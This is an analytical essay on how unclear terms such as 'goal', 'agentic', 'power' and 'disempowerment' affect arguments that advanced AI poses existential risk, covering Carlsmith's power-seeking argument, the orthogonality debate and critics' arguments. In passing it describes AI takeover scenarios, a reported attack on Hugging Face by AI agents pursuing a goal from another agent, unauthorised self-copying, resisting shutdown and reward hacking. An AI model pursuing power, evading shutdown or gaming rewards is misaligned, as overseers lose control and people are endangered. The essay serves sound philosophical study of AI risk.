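# Reasoning from unclear premises to catastrophic risk

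## Unclear concepts, unknown probabilities and the argument used as the example

An argument for catastrophic risk is a chain of claims that leads to a grave conclusion, such as that a new technology has a real chance of destroying humanity. Some of these arguments depend on a premise whose key word has no generally accepted definition. The best-known case concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers worry that advanced AI systems will have goals, that some of these goals will conflict with what humans want, and that the systems will take power from humans to achieve them. They fear the result will be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Yet philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what it takes for a machine to have a goal.

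An unclear concept is a word whose meaning is vague, multiple or unfinished, so that two people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it applies. A reading is any precise meaning that someone could give the word. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes the agents as having adopted the goal of hacking the site, a goal that came from another AI agent and not from any human. Someone who believes that only the human operators of software can have goals could read every log of the attack, find no factual error in that description and still reject it. More logs would not settle the disagreement, though this person would also need to identify a human who had the goal.

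The usual responses to a doubtful premise are to reject the argument or accept it, and both work badly when the premise is unclear. Vagueness alone is not a good reason to reject an argument, because nearly all useful language is somewhat vague, including good warnings such as "the dam is badly cracked". Simply accepting the argument is also a mistake, because it may seem strong only because one word is vague enough to make every step seem acceptable.

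### Premises, credences and expected value

A premise is a claim that an argument starts from, and the conclusion is the claim the premises are meant to support. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument "Every thermostat has goals; whatever has goals wants power; so every thermostat wants power" is valid, but hardly anyone would call it sound.

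Validity and soundness are all-or-nothing, whereas beliefs about the future come in degrees. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true: the probability that a house floods this year may be small, and the probability that it floods if the river bursts its banks much larger. The probability that two claims are both true follows from these:

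P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

For a longer chain one keeps multiplying, and judges each new claim on the supposition that all the earlier ones hold.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £10,000, for example, is an expected loss of £100. A large enough loss can therefore dominate a decision even if it is unlikely, so believing that an argument for existential catastrophe is probably wrong does not, by itself, justify ignoring it.

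All of this assumes that the claims are definite. A person can have a credence that it will rain in Oslo tomorrow because it is fairly clear what would count as rain. But "Advanced AI will have goals" could express several claims, depending on what "goals" means, and the same person might reasonably find one nearly certain and another far-fetched.

### The power-seeking argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the worry about AI and power into an explicit argument with six premises. The labels below come from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, who criticises the argument and regards Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of it. By 2070:

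1. **Possibility.** It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks conferring significant power (scientific research, say, or military strategy), that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power over humans would bring about.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
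3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build systems of this sort that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking.** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives.
5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow to the point of permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity.
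6. **Catastrophe.** This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith states every premise after Possibility on the condition that all the earlier ones are true, and he combines rough credences in the premises into an overall estimate. Thorstad restates them as unconditional claims. In the conditional form, an unclear phrase in Possibility, such as "plans in pursuit of objectives", also affects the other five premises, because readers must judge each of them supposing that Possibility is true. Readers who have not settled what the phrase means do not yet know what they are supposing when they ask whether the systems it describes would seek power.

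Much of the support for Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), illustrates the thesis with a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Even this system would find money useful, because it could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs.

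Several concepts in the argument are unclear, beginning with *agentic*. Carlsmith applies the word to systems that use a model of the world to plan how to reach their objectives, and then act on the plan. He includes MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, but excludes thermostats and forest fires. A system can use any algorithm, as long as its internal process is close enough to planning to justify the predictions one would make about a planner. This standard is sensible but loose, and Carlsmith lists "muddyness" about such abstractions among his top candidates for how arguments of this type might mislead.

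The concept of a *goal* is no clearer, and "objective" is only another word for it. Bales and colleagues point out that instrumental convergence presupposes that AI systems have goals of some kind, and they think this assumption may deserve further scrutiny. People ordinarily use the word broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for example, counts as goals both a small business's aim of staying solvent and an artist's aim of making a "good" piece of art. Researchers who want to test for goals in machines either observe behaviour or look for goals in a model's internal states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds difficulties in the assumptions behind both methods.

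The problem with *misaligned* is that it has too many definitions, and Thorstad collects three. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, so a trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned. Leonard Dung compares a model's goals, values or objective function with the ones its designers want it to have. These definitions classify many cases the same way, but not all. If a swindler designs software that faithfully pursues his aims, it is aligned by Dung's definition, but most people would call its goals undesirable from a human perspective.

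Carlsmith uses *power* to mean, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents to pursue a wide variety of objectives. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three things that *disempowerment* could mean. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, including even the capacity to get food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative. A person's credence in the Disempowerment premise should therefore depend on which form of disempowerment they have in mind.

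Other writers use "disempowerment" even more broadly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes AI progressively displacing people from the economy and other social systems until human influence is permanently gone, without any system seizing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the term so that people could be numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered, if they had lost meaningful influence over civilisation and had no realistic way of ever regaining it. At the mild end, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in transcripts of single conversations with AI assistants, such as a chat in which someone is pressured into a value judgement that is not authentically theirs. Evidence that this happens often would have little bearing on whether Carlsmith's fifth premise is true.

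### Two meanings of "ambiguity"

In everyday English, an ambiguous statement has more than one meaning. Economists and decision theorists use "ambiguity" for situations in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, which they have studied since Daniel Ellsberg's experiments on bets with unknown odds. People discussing AI risk use the word in both senses, often within the same conversation.

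One claim about AI risk is that before 2035 some AI system will copy itself without permission to a computer outside its developer's control and run there for a month. Apart from minor questions of wording, it is reasonably clear what would make this true, but people lack a well-supported probability for it. Decision theorists call this ambiguity. Another claim is that before 2035 some AI system will have goals of its own. People may lack a probability for this claim too, but they also don't agree on what would make it true.

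One way to tell an unclear concept from an unknown probability is to imagine a complete record of the facts, covering every action of every system and every computation behind it. If the record would settle the disagreement, it was about facts or probabilities, but if informed people could study the whole record and still disagree, the concept is unclear. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, a dispute over a borderline case is also a dispute about a fact. This makes little practical difference here, since no experiment would reveal the boundary.

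Real cases often contain both problems. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, executes complex strategies over long periods, and Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether the program does something close enough to agentic planning. Part of that question is factual and depends on what the program computes when it chooses a move. The rest depends on how close is close enough, which even a perfect understanding of the program would not settle. More research can supply missing facts and probabilities, but an unclear concept requires someone to decide how to use a word. How hard that decision is depends on why the word is unclear.

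### Five kinds of linguistic uncertainty

Conservation biologists have long faced this problem, because laws protect "endangered species" and neither word has a sharp boundary. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Mark Burgman, 2002) separates epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts, from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the language used to state them. What decision theorists call ambiguity is epistemic. The paper divides linguistic uncertainty into five kinds and proposes a treatment for each. The power-seeking argument contains examples of all five.

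**Vagueness.** A vague word has borderline cases. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. "High-impact", in the Power-seeking premise, is vague in this way. The simplest treatment is to draw a line, as Carlsmith does at more than a trillion dollars of damage. The line is arbitrary only for cases close to it, such as damage of 999 billion dollars. Other treatments keep the vagueness. Fuzzy set theory lets a thing belong to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. Supervaluation counts a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, so sentences about clear cases are still true or false, and only those about borderline cases are neither. "Agentic" is harder to treat than "high-impact" because there is no single scale on which to draw a line. Carlsmith notes that likeness to human planning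 varies along many dimensions, including the sophistication and flexibility of the models and plans involved. For such words, Regan and her colleagues recommend first constructing a measure with several dimensions, then treating it like any other vague quantity.

**Context dependence.** The meaning of some words depends on context (a small elephant is not a small animal), so an argument that uses them should specify the context. Carlsmith defines advanced capability in terms of tasks that grant significant power "in today's world", and he notes that which tasks do so can change dramatically as society and technology change. If most people had excellent AI assistance with hacking and security, outperforming the best unaided human hacker might give a system very little power. A forecast for 2070 therefore has to specify whether it means tasks that grant power in today's world or in the world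 of 2070.

**Ambiguity proper.** This is the everyday sense, one word with several distinct meanings, and the treatment is to say which one is intended. "Power" is the example that matters most. Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), whose theorems about power-seeking Thorstad examines, give a precise definition that is close to power-to:

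Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V*(s) is the most reward that the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. E is an average over the different rewards that the agent might care about, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has power if it is well placed to get what it wants, whatever that is. This definition is precise, but Thorstad observes that Turner's results are equally compatible with the agent positioning itself to benefit humanity or to save the whales. The Disempowerment premise concerns humans losing out to machines, and an increase in one agent's power-to does not entail that.

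A statement is **underspecified** when it is too general for its purpose, even if none of its words has a double meaning. The remedy is to add whatever detail is available and set the narrowest bounds one can defend. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord defines "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but deliberately leaves open how the futures still available to humanity determine that potential. Carlsmith shows that the choice matters. If potential is the value of the best future still open, an AI takeover might not count as a catastrophe, because the AI system could still bring about very good futures if it wanted to. If potential is the expected value of the future, then a piece of bad news could count as one, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than people thought. Carlsmith settles for a drastic reduction in the value of the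 paths along which civilisation could *realistically* develop. This excludes the most awkward cases, and he invites readers to substitute their own definition.

**Indeterminacy of theoretical terms.** A theoretical term gets its meaning from its place in a theory, and while the theory is incomplete, past usage does not determine how to apply the term to new cases. In a well-known example from the philosopher Hartry Field, physicists before Einstein used "mass" without confusion, but relativity theory distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, and earlier usage had not fixed which one the word referred to. Newton could not have settled the question by being more careful, because nobody had the theory in which it arises. Regan and her colleagues recommend deciding on the term's future use when the need arises. In the AI argument, "goal" as applied to machines is the example, and "agentic"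 is probably another.

### Why defining the terms is sometimes not enough

"Define your terms" is good advice for most of this list. A speaker can specify which kind of "power" they mean, or what sum counts as "high-impact". These definitions require no new discoveries, and two speakers who choose different ones can each continue with their own version of the argument.

"Goal" is just as easy to define, but the definition has to preserve two links that the power-seeking argument depends on. Goals are supposed to be useful enough that developers will build systems with them, or to emerge in training, and they are supposed to lead systems to pursue money, computing resources and survival. If a definition breaks either link, it no longer describes the kind of goal the argument is about. Suppose that a system has a goal whenever it reliably tends to bring about a certain outcome. Then machines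 with goals are already everywhere, and forest fires, in effect, have goals too. The researcher Katja Grace often uses fire as an example of something that satisfies many proposed definitions of agency without being an agent, and nobody expects a fire to deceive people to avoid being put out. A much more demanding definition might better support the step to power-seeking, but it would be doubtful whether anyone will ever build a system that meets it, so the uncertainty would now be about whether a premise is true rather than what a word means.

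Carlsmith tries to deal with this problem in his definitions. He wants agentic planning and strategic awareness to be robust enough to support the prediction that a system will seek power by default if it is planning in pursuit of a problematic objective, power would promote that objective, and its model of the world enables it to recognise this. He concedes that weaker versions of the concepts may not warrant the prediction. Finding out whether the systems people build will have the stronger versions requires studying those systems, because a definition cannot settle it.

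A more drastic proposal is to drop the unclear terms and talk only about behaviour. Carlsmith considers this too, and allows that one could describe AI systems that cause catastrophes without mentioning agency or objectives. But one would then need another reason to expect such behaviour. He judges instrumental convergence to be the strongest reason available, and it is a claim about what helps an agent achieve its goals. He allows for a version of the argument based on how trained systems generalise to new situations, which could perhaps do without the unclear concept if someone worked it out in detail. At present he thinks the argument is stronger with the concept.

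So the meaning of "goal" has to wait, at least in part, for a better understanding of the systems. Carlsmith expects many of the concepts in this area to change and improve as people gain experience with advanced AI, much as the concept of mass did. Five years after his report, *Math for AI safety* still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as something for mathematicians to work towards. It also notes that researchers can meanwhile track an AI system's agency without defining "goal", by recording the difficulty of the tasks it completes about half the time. The advice to decide when the need arises suits a biologist who must put a population on a protected list by a deadline and can revise the list if taxonomists change their minds. People who make decisions about AI risk have deadlines too, but if the power-seeking argument is correct, they may not be able to correct their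 decisions afterwards.

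## Testing whether a word keeps one meaning throughout an argument

People who have not settled what a word means can still check whether an argument uses it consistently. Using one word in two meanings within an argument is called equivocation, and it makes the argument invalid. Take "Feathers are light; whatever is light is not dark; so no feather is dark." Both premises sound true, but the first needs "light" to mean "not heavy" and the second needs it to mean "pale". The test for this has three steps:

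1. List the readings that the unclear word could have.
2. Put one reading at a time into the whole argument, and mark which premises are true.
3. Ask whether any single reading makes every premise true and the conclusion follow.

If "light" means "not heavy", the second premise, that nothing light is dark, is false, because a crow's feather is both. If it means "pale", the first premise, that all feathers are light, is false, because a crow's feather is dark. The argument fails on both readings, though one reading that made both premises true would have been enough. A failed test is conclusive only if the list of readings is complete, and somebody may later think of another. If an argument does work on some reading, its conclusion must be checked on that reading too, because it may no longer describe anything that people were worried about.

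### Two readings of "intelligence"

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) applies this kind of test to a shorter argument than Carlsmith's. The first premise, which the paper calls the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

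The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph, with intelligence on one and final goals on the other. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. Without this premise, one could hope that a superintelligent machine would be too wise to harm people for the sake of paperclips.

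Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but on different readings of "intelligence". Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". They call this general intelligence, and think the singularity claim needs it. When Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis, however, he uses "intelligence" for roughly the capacity to work out effective means to given ends, which they call instrumental intelligence. Their reasoning fits in a small table:

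| Reading of "intelligence" | Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape control | Any level of intelligence can go with any goals |
|---|---|---|
| General | True | Doubtful, because the AI could reflect on its goals and revise them |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because the AI could not look beyond the problem it was given | True |

Neither row contains two true premises. In their version of the table, they mark the two doubtful cells "Inconsistent?", so they do not claim a proof.

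The doubt in the first row is based on what humans can do. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the result. Someone raised to spend their life counting sand could come to see this as a waste, and we would expect an intellect far better than ours to be capable of the same insight.

For the second row, Müller and Cannon point to programs that already play chess and Go at a superhuman level without threatening anyone. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. In a well-known scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a chess computer realises that it would win more often if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. To realise this, the computer has to consider the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle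 to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general should be unable to question its final goal. It seems arbitrary to them that a vastly improved Go program could arrive at the thought "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never at "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals. This would save the argument, but they object that its defenders have neither stated nor justified the assumption. The second is to assume that an AI could know what is right and still have no motivation to do it. They think this assumption would need a substantial defence of its own and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They conclude that there is no sound argument of this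 type yet, but allow that they may have missed something and that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could still do very significant damage.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He starts from four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raise about why a superintelligent AI might keep a bad goal:

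1. **It cannot reflect on its goals.** Häggström rules this out by definition. Ethical reasoning is a domain of interest, so a superintelligence must be better at it than humans are.
2. **It can reflect on them, but does not.** It will certainly think about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. He regards it as an open question how often it would reflect on its final goal, and the answer may depend on how people design it.
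3. **It reflects on them, but does not revise them.** This is the answer he defends, with some exceptions.
4. **It revises them, but does not act on the revision.** He rules this out too, because an AI's goal, as he uses the word, is whatever the AI acts to achieve.

He defends the third answer with a thought experiment. An AI that wants to maximise paperclips considers whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion to compare the two goals. Because its goal is still to maximise paperclips, the criterion is which choice would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be to keep the present goal.

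The exceptions, in which an AI would change its final goal, involve other agents. Suppose that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the captive refuses, it will destroy every paperclip it finds. The captive would then rewrite its own goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström therefore sees no need for a second kind of intelligence, even to explain a change of final goal. He suspects that every aspect of intelligence could serve some goal or other.

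He answers the complaint about the Go program by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. Every thought humans can have is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But greater intelligence can make a false thought, such as "The moon is made of green cheese", less strongly accessible. One thought Müller and Cannon list is "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal." If "utility" means the number of games of Go that the program wins, this is false, because killing everyone while winning just as many games has zero utility.

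One could object that "utility" should mean something else, such as pleasure minus suffering. Häggström agrees that the program could then work out that killing everyone has negative utility, but he asks why it would care. He thinks the most promising answer would combine three controversial claims: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but concedes that it would defeat most of his reasoning. He also concedes that his defence of stable goals is slightly circular, because it assumes that such goals are possible. Even if the three claims were true, humans might not be safe, because if the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that obeyed it might convert our bodies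 into something better at experiencing pleasure.

He also discusses a middle position, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. An AI that keeps revising its goals might settle on any of several stable ones. The number of possible stopping points could lie anywhere between nearly every goal, as the orthogonality thesis implies, and only one, as the Moral Realism Tall Order implies.

### What the exchange settles

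Häggström has the stronger argument about equivocation. "Intelligence" can mean skill at achieving goals across all domains, including skill at understanding ethics. A machine that is superintelligent in this sense can do everything that made the singularity claim plausible, and according to the orthogonality thesis it could still have a terrible final goal. As Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning and still not be motivated by its conclusions.

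This does not show that the orthogonality thesis is true on the new reading. Humans seem to be a counterexample, since they revise their goals after reflection. Häggström suggests that we do this because we are confused about what our goals are. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikes seem to count against this.

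Dung's other reply is stronger because it is about machines. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible. The method works with almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because doing so earns points. So their skill is independent of their goals, at least if maximising reward counts as a goal. Dung leaves it open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

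Dung also limits the exception that Häggström allowed for moral realism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right involves a motivation (or a reason) to do it. Even if both views are true, Dung argues, internalism only determines what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, an internalist will say that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but that classification does not prevent the deaths.

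A more radical objection is that intelligence cannot be separated from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That might rule out a pure paperclip maximiser, at least among evolved minds. But it is little reassurance about machines, because one of the things people fear is a machine that values its own survival.

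The argument now depends most on the word "goal". A biologist asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser could not recognise a better goal and switch to it. He answered that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like "maximise paperclips until you find something worthier". This use of "goal" makes it true by definition that reflection never changes a final goal, but it also makes it doubtful whether the systems people build will have final goals.

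### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to find out how much of a disagreement like this is about words. He begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. People who agree about all the movements can disagree only about the phrase "go round".

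Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, then see whether the parties can still state part of their original disagreement. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise, it was probably verbal. For a dispute about what X is, he suggests replacing the word with X₁ and X₂, one for each side's definition, and asking whether the two sides disagree about either.

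Removing the word "intelligence" from the exchange above resolves part of the dispute. Müller and Cannon say that reflecting on final goals goes beyond instrumental intelligence, and Häggström says that all intelligence is instrumental, but they agree that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals. They still disagree about whether a machine that can do everything the human mind can do, only better, would usually keep the final goal it started with. Häggström accepts that it would, whereas Müller and Cannon see no good reason to. This disagreement is about what such machines would do, so no definition will settle it.

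The method may fail for some words because they express ideas so basic that the language has no other way to state the disagreement. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral word is "good". If its speakers ban the word, they can no longer state their moral disputes, but this doesn't show that the disputes were verbal. Much of the argument about moral realism depends on the claim that some goals are "better" than others, and banning "better" could cause the same problem.

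Chalmers also warns that agreement can be merely verbal. Two people might both sign a statement that advanced AI will have goals, when one is thinking of a chess program and the other of a machine that schemes to stay switched on.

### Retreating to a safer claim

Even if every argument for a view is free of equivocation, its defenders can move between a bold claim and a safe one. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle. The bold claim is the bailey, pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the safe claim is the motte, a secure tower. Defenders retreat to the safe claim when challenged and return to the bold one when the challenge ends. In a later post on the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel explains that this is strictly neither a fallacy nor an equivocation, because a doctrine is a set of claims, not a single argument.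 Different people can even defend the two claims. It becomes a fallacy when someone offers the evidence for the safe claim as if it supported the bold one.

The orthogonality thesis is easy to read either as the safe claim that a superintelligence *could* have almost any final goal, or as the bold claim that it may well have a dangerous one. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, Dung points out, superintelligent systems would probably turn out moral by default. That is compatible with the safe claim, which is how Bostrom states the thesis, but it would undermine the argument for existential risk.

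Retreating to a weaker claim can be honest. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in *every* environment, from a weak version, on which each such pair is possible in *some* environment. Cases like the captured paperclip maximiser refute only the strong version. Someone can fairly fall back on the weak version if they then recheck the whole argument using it.

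An arguer can also fall back on a weaker meaning of "risk". Häggström takes the conclusion to mean only that the probability of catastrophe is above zero, and his defence of the argument succeeds easily on that reading. He adds that he does not mean a tiny probability, and puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%. But his reasons for that figure are in a separate book, and the two premises do not support it.

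### Critics' words can be unclear too

People who reject the worry about AI also use unclear terms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and proponents use words such as "existential" and "catastrophic" without clearly separating them. They include Carlsmith in this criticism, which is a little harsh given how carefully he uses "existential catastrophe". They also reconstruct three arguments popular in the media, and the test can be applied to these too.

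One argument holds that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human frailty, meaning limitations such as recklessness, ignorance and malice. The conclusion is that, because we already have good reasons to reduce human frailty, we need not spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that separate groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when their work is combined. A defender could count failing to foresee the combination as frailty, but then nearly every harm from technology involves frailty, and the premise is trivially true. Reducing frailty in this broad sense may well require studying takeover scenarios, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument is therefore plausible only if "frailty" has a broad meaning in the first premise and a narrow one in the last step.

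Another argument is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm that AI is doing now. Swoboda and colleagues accept that it could cause some distraction, since there may be trade-offs between the two. But the evidence they review does not show that it has caused much, and they note that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. "It distracts" is therefore easy to defend if it means that there is some distraction, but it is a reason to stop discussing existential risk only if the distraction is large.

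The last argument is that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it could stop a dangerous AI, for example by not building it or by switching it off. If a checkpoint is any moment when a different decision would prevent disaster, there may be many. But the argument is reassuring only if there are moments when people will recognise the danger and be able to act together, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that we can count on those. They also argue that switching off a superintelligence would probably fail, because by Bostrom's definition it would be far better than humans at persuasion and planning. By the same definition it would also be far better at ethics, so anyone who relies on this reply has to explain why it would not care about the ethics it understands.

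## What "goals" can mean for an advanced AI, and which meaning the argument needs

The power-seeking argument needs a reading of "goal" on which two claims are true together: that people will build advanced AI systems with goals (or that training will produce them by accident), and that these systems will seek power in ways that endanger humanity. Writers on AI risk use the word in at least five ways:

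| What having a goal means | Do current systems meet it? | Do training and commerce favour it? | Does dangerous power-seeking follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility maximisation:** always taking the action that scores best on one fixed measure | No, because it needs too much computation | Partly, but customers also have reasons to avoid it | Yes, for many long-term goals |
| **Persistent steering:** reaching an outcome in spite of varied obstacles | Yes, on some tasks | Yes, strongly | Perhaps, if the outcome is hard enough to reach |
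| **Best interpretation:** behaving in a way that a goal explains better than anything else does | Often | Yes, because useful behaviour is often easy to explain in this way | It depends on which goal explains the behaviour |
| **Inner representation:** containing something that stands for an outcome and causes behaviour that promotes it | Unclear | Unclear for training; customers pay for results, whatever their inner cause | It depends on the outcome and on how the system plans |
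| **Weak pseudo-agency:** promoting an outcome in familiar settings only | Yes | Yes, for routine work | Probably not |

### Maximisers and weak pseudo-agents

Utility maximisation is the most precise of these readings. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), accepts that many systems of this kind would be dangerous. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that gives it influence over the outcome, which could include all the resources in the universe. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube are rivals if either project could fail for lack of energy, even though they might seem able to settle on red cubes.

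The danger also depends on how much the system values the distant future. Grace gives the example of a chess player who mainly wants to win the current game before the clock runs out. Gathering resources to get better at chess would only waste the player's time.

No real machine maximises expected utility perfectly, because the calculation is intractable. But Levinstein and Rushing (2023) note in *Robustness and Resource Control* that one can represent nearly any behaviour as maximising the expected value of some utility function. For example, we could describe a rock as maximising the time it spends lying still. Saying that an AI maximises expected utility therefore predicts power-seeking only if we also say something about which outcomes have high utility.

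Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards an outcome without being a utility maximiser, and she considers humans pseudo-agents at best. She describes a range of systems, from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to one that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, buying research, influencing your culture and building a vast mining empire.

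Weak pseudo-agents are even less like maximisers than humans are. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough well-chosen reflexes, it could reliably tidy a house, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to become more single-minded.

Commercial pressure does not clearly favour maximisers over weak pseudo-agents. Customers want some goal-directedness because it saves them from working out how to achieve their objectives. But if maximisers cause disasters when their objectives are slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller, unwelcome surprises that customers will notice. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to settle on systems that stop well short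 of maximisation, though perhaps not as far short as would be best for society, because some side effects will harm people other than the customer.

Some people argue that systems with goals will turn themselves into maximisers, because a system with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards than it could, and so has a reason to modify itself. Grace thinks this is broadly right, but she doubts that the modifications must have a sensible result. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

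In 2022, Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something more like the robot made of reflexes, but she added that the systems of the time were not the ones people worried about. Her guess no longer fits the most capable AI agents, which can work on a problem for days and try another approach when one fails.

### Steering around obstacles

Häggström uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve, which is close to what the table calls persistent steering. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares similarly uses "wanting" in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it keeps turning back towards it when something gets in the way, whatever is happening inside the system. This excludes forest fires, which do not adjust their course to get round a firebreak. Soares argues that the ability to complete long, difficult tasks tends to come with this kind of wanting, because such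 tasks are full of unforeseen obstacles.

Developers have a strong commercial incentive to build AIs capable of persistent steering, since an assistant that gives up at the first error message is worth little to customers. Training that rewards finished tasks also favours persistent steering.

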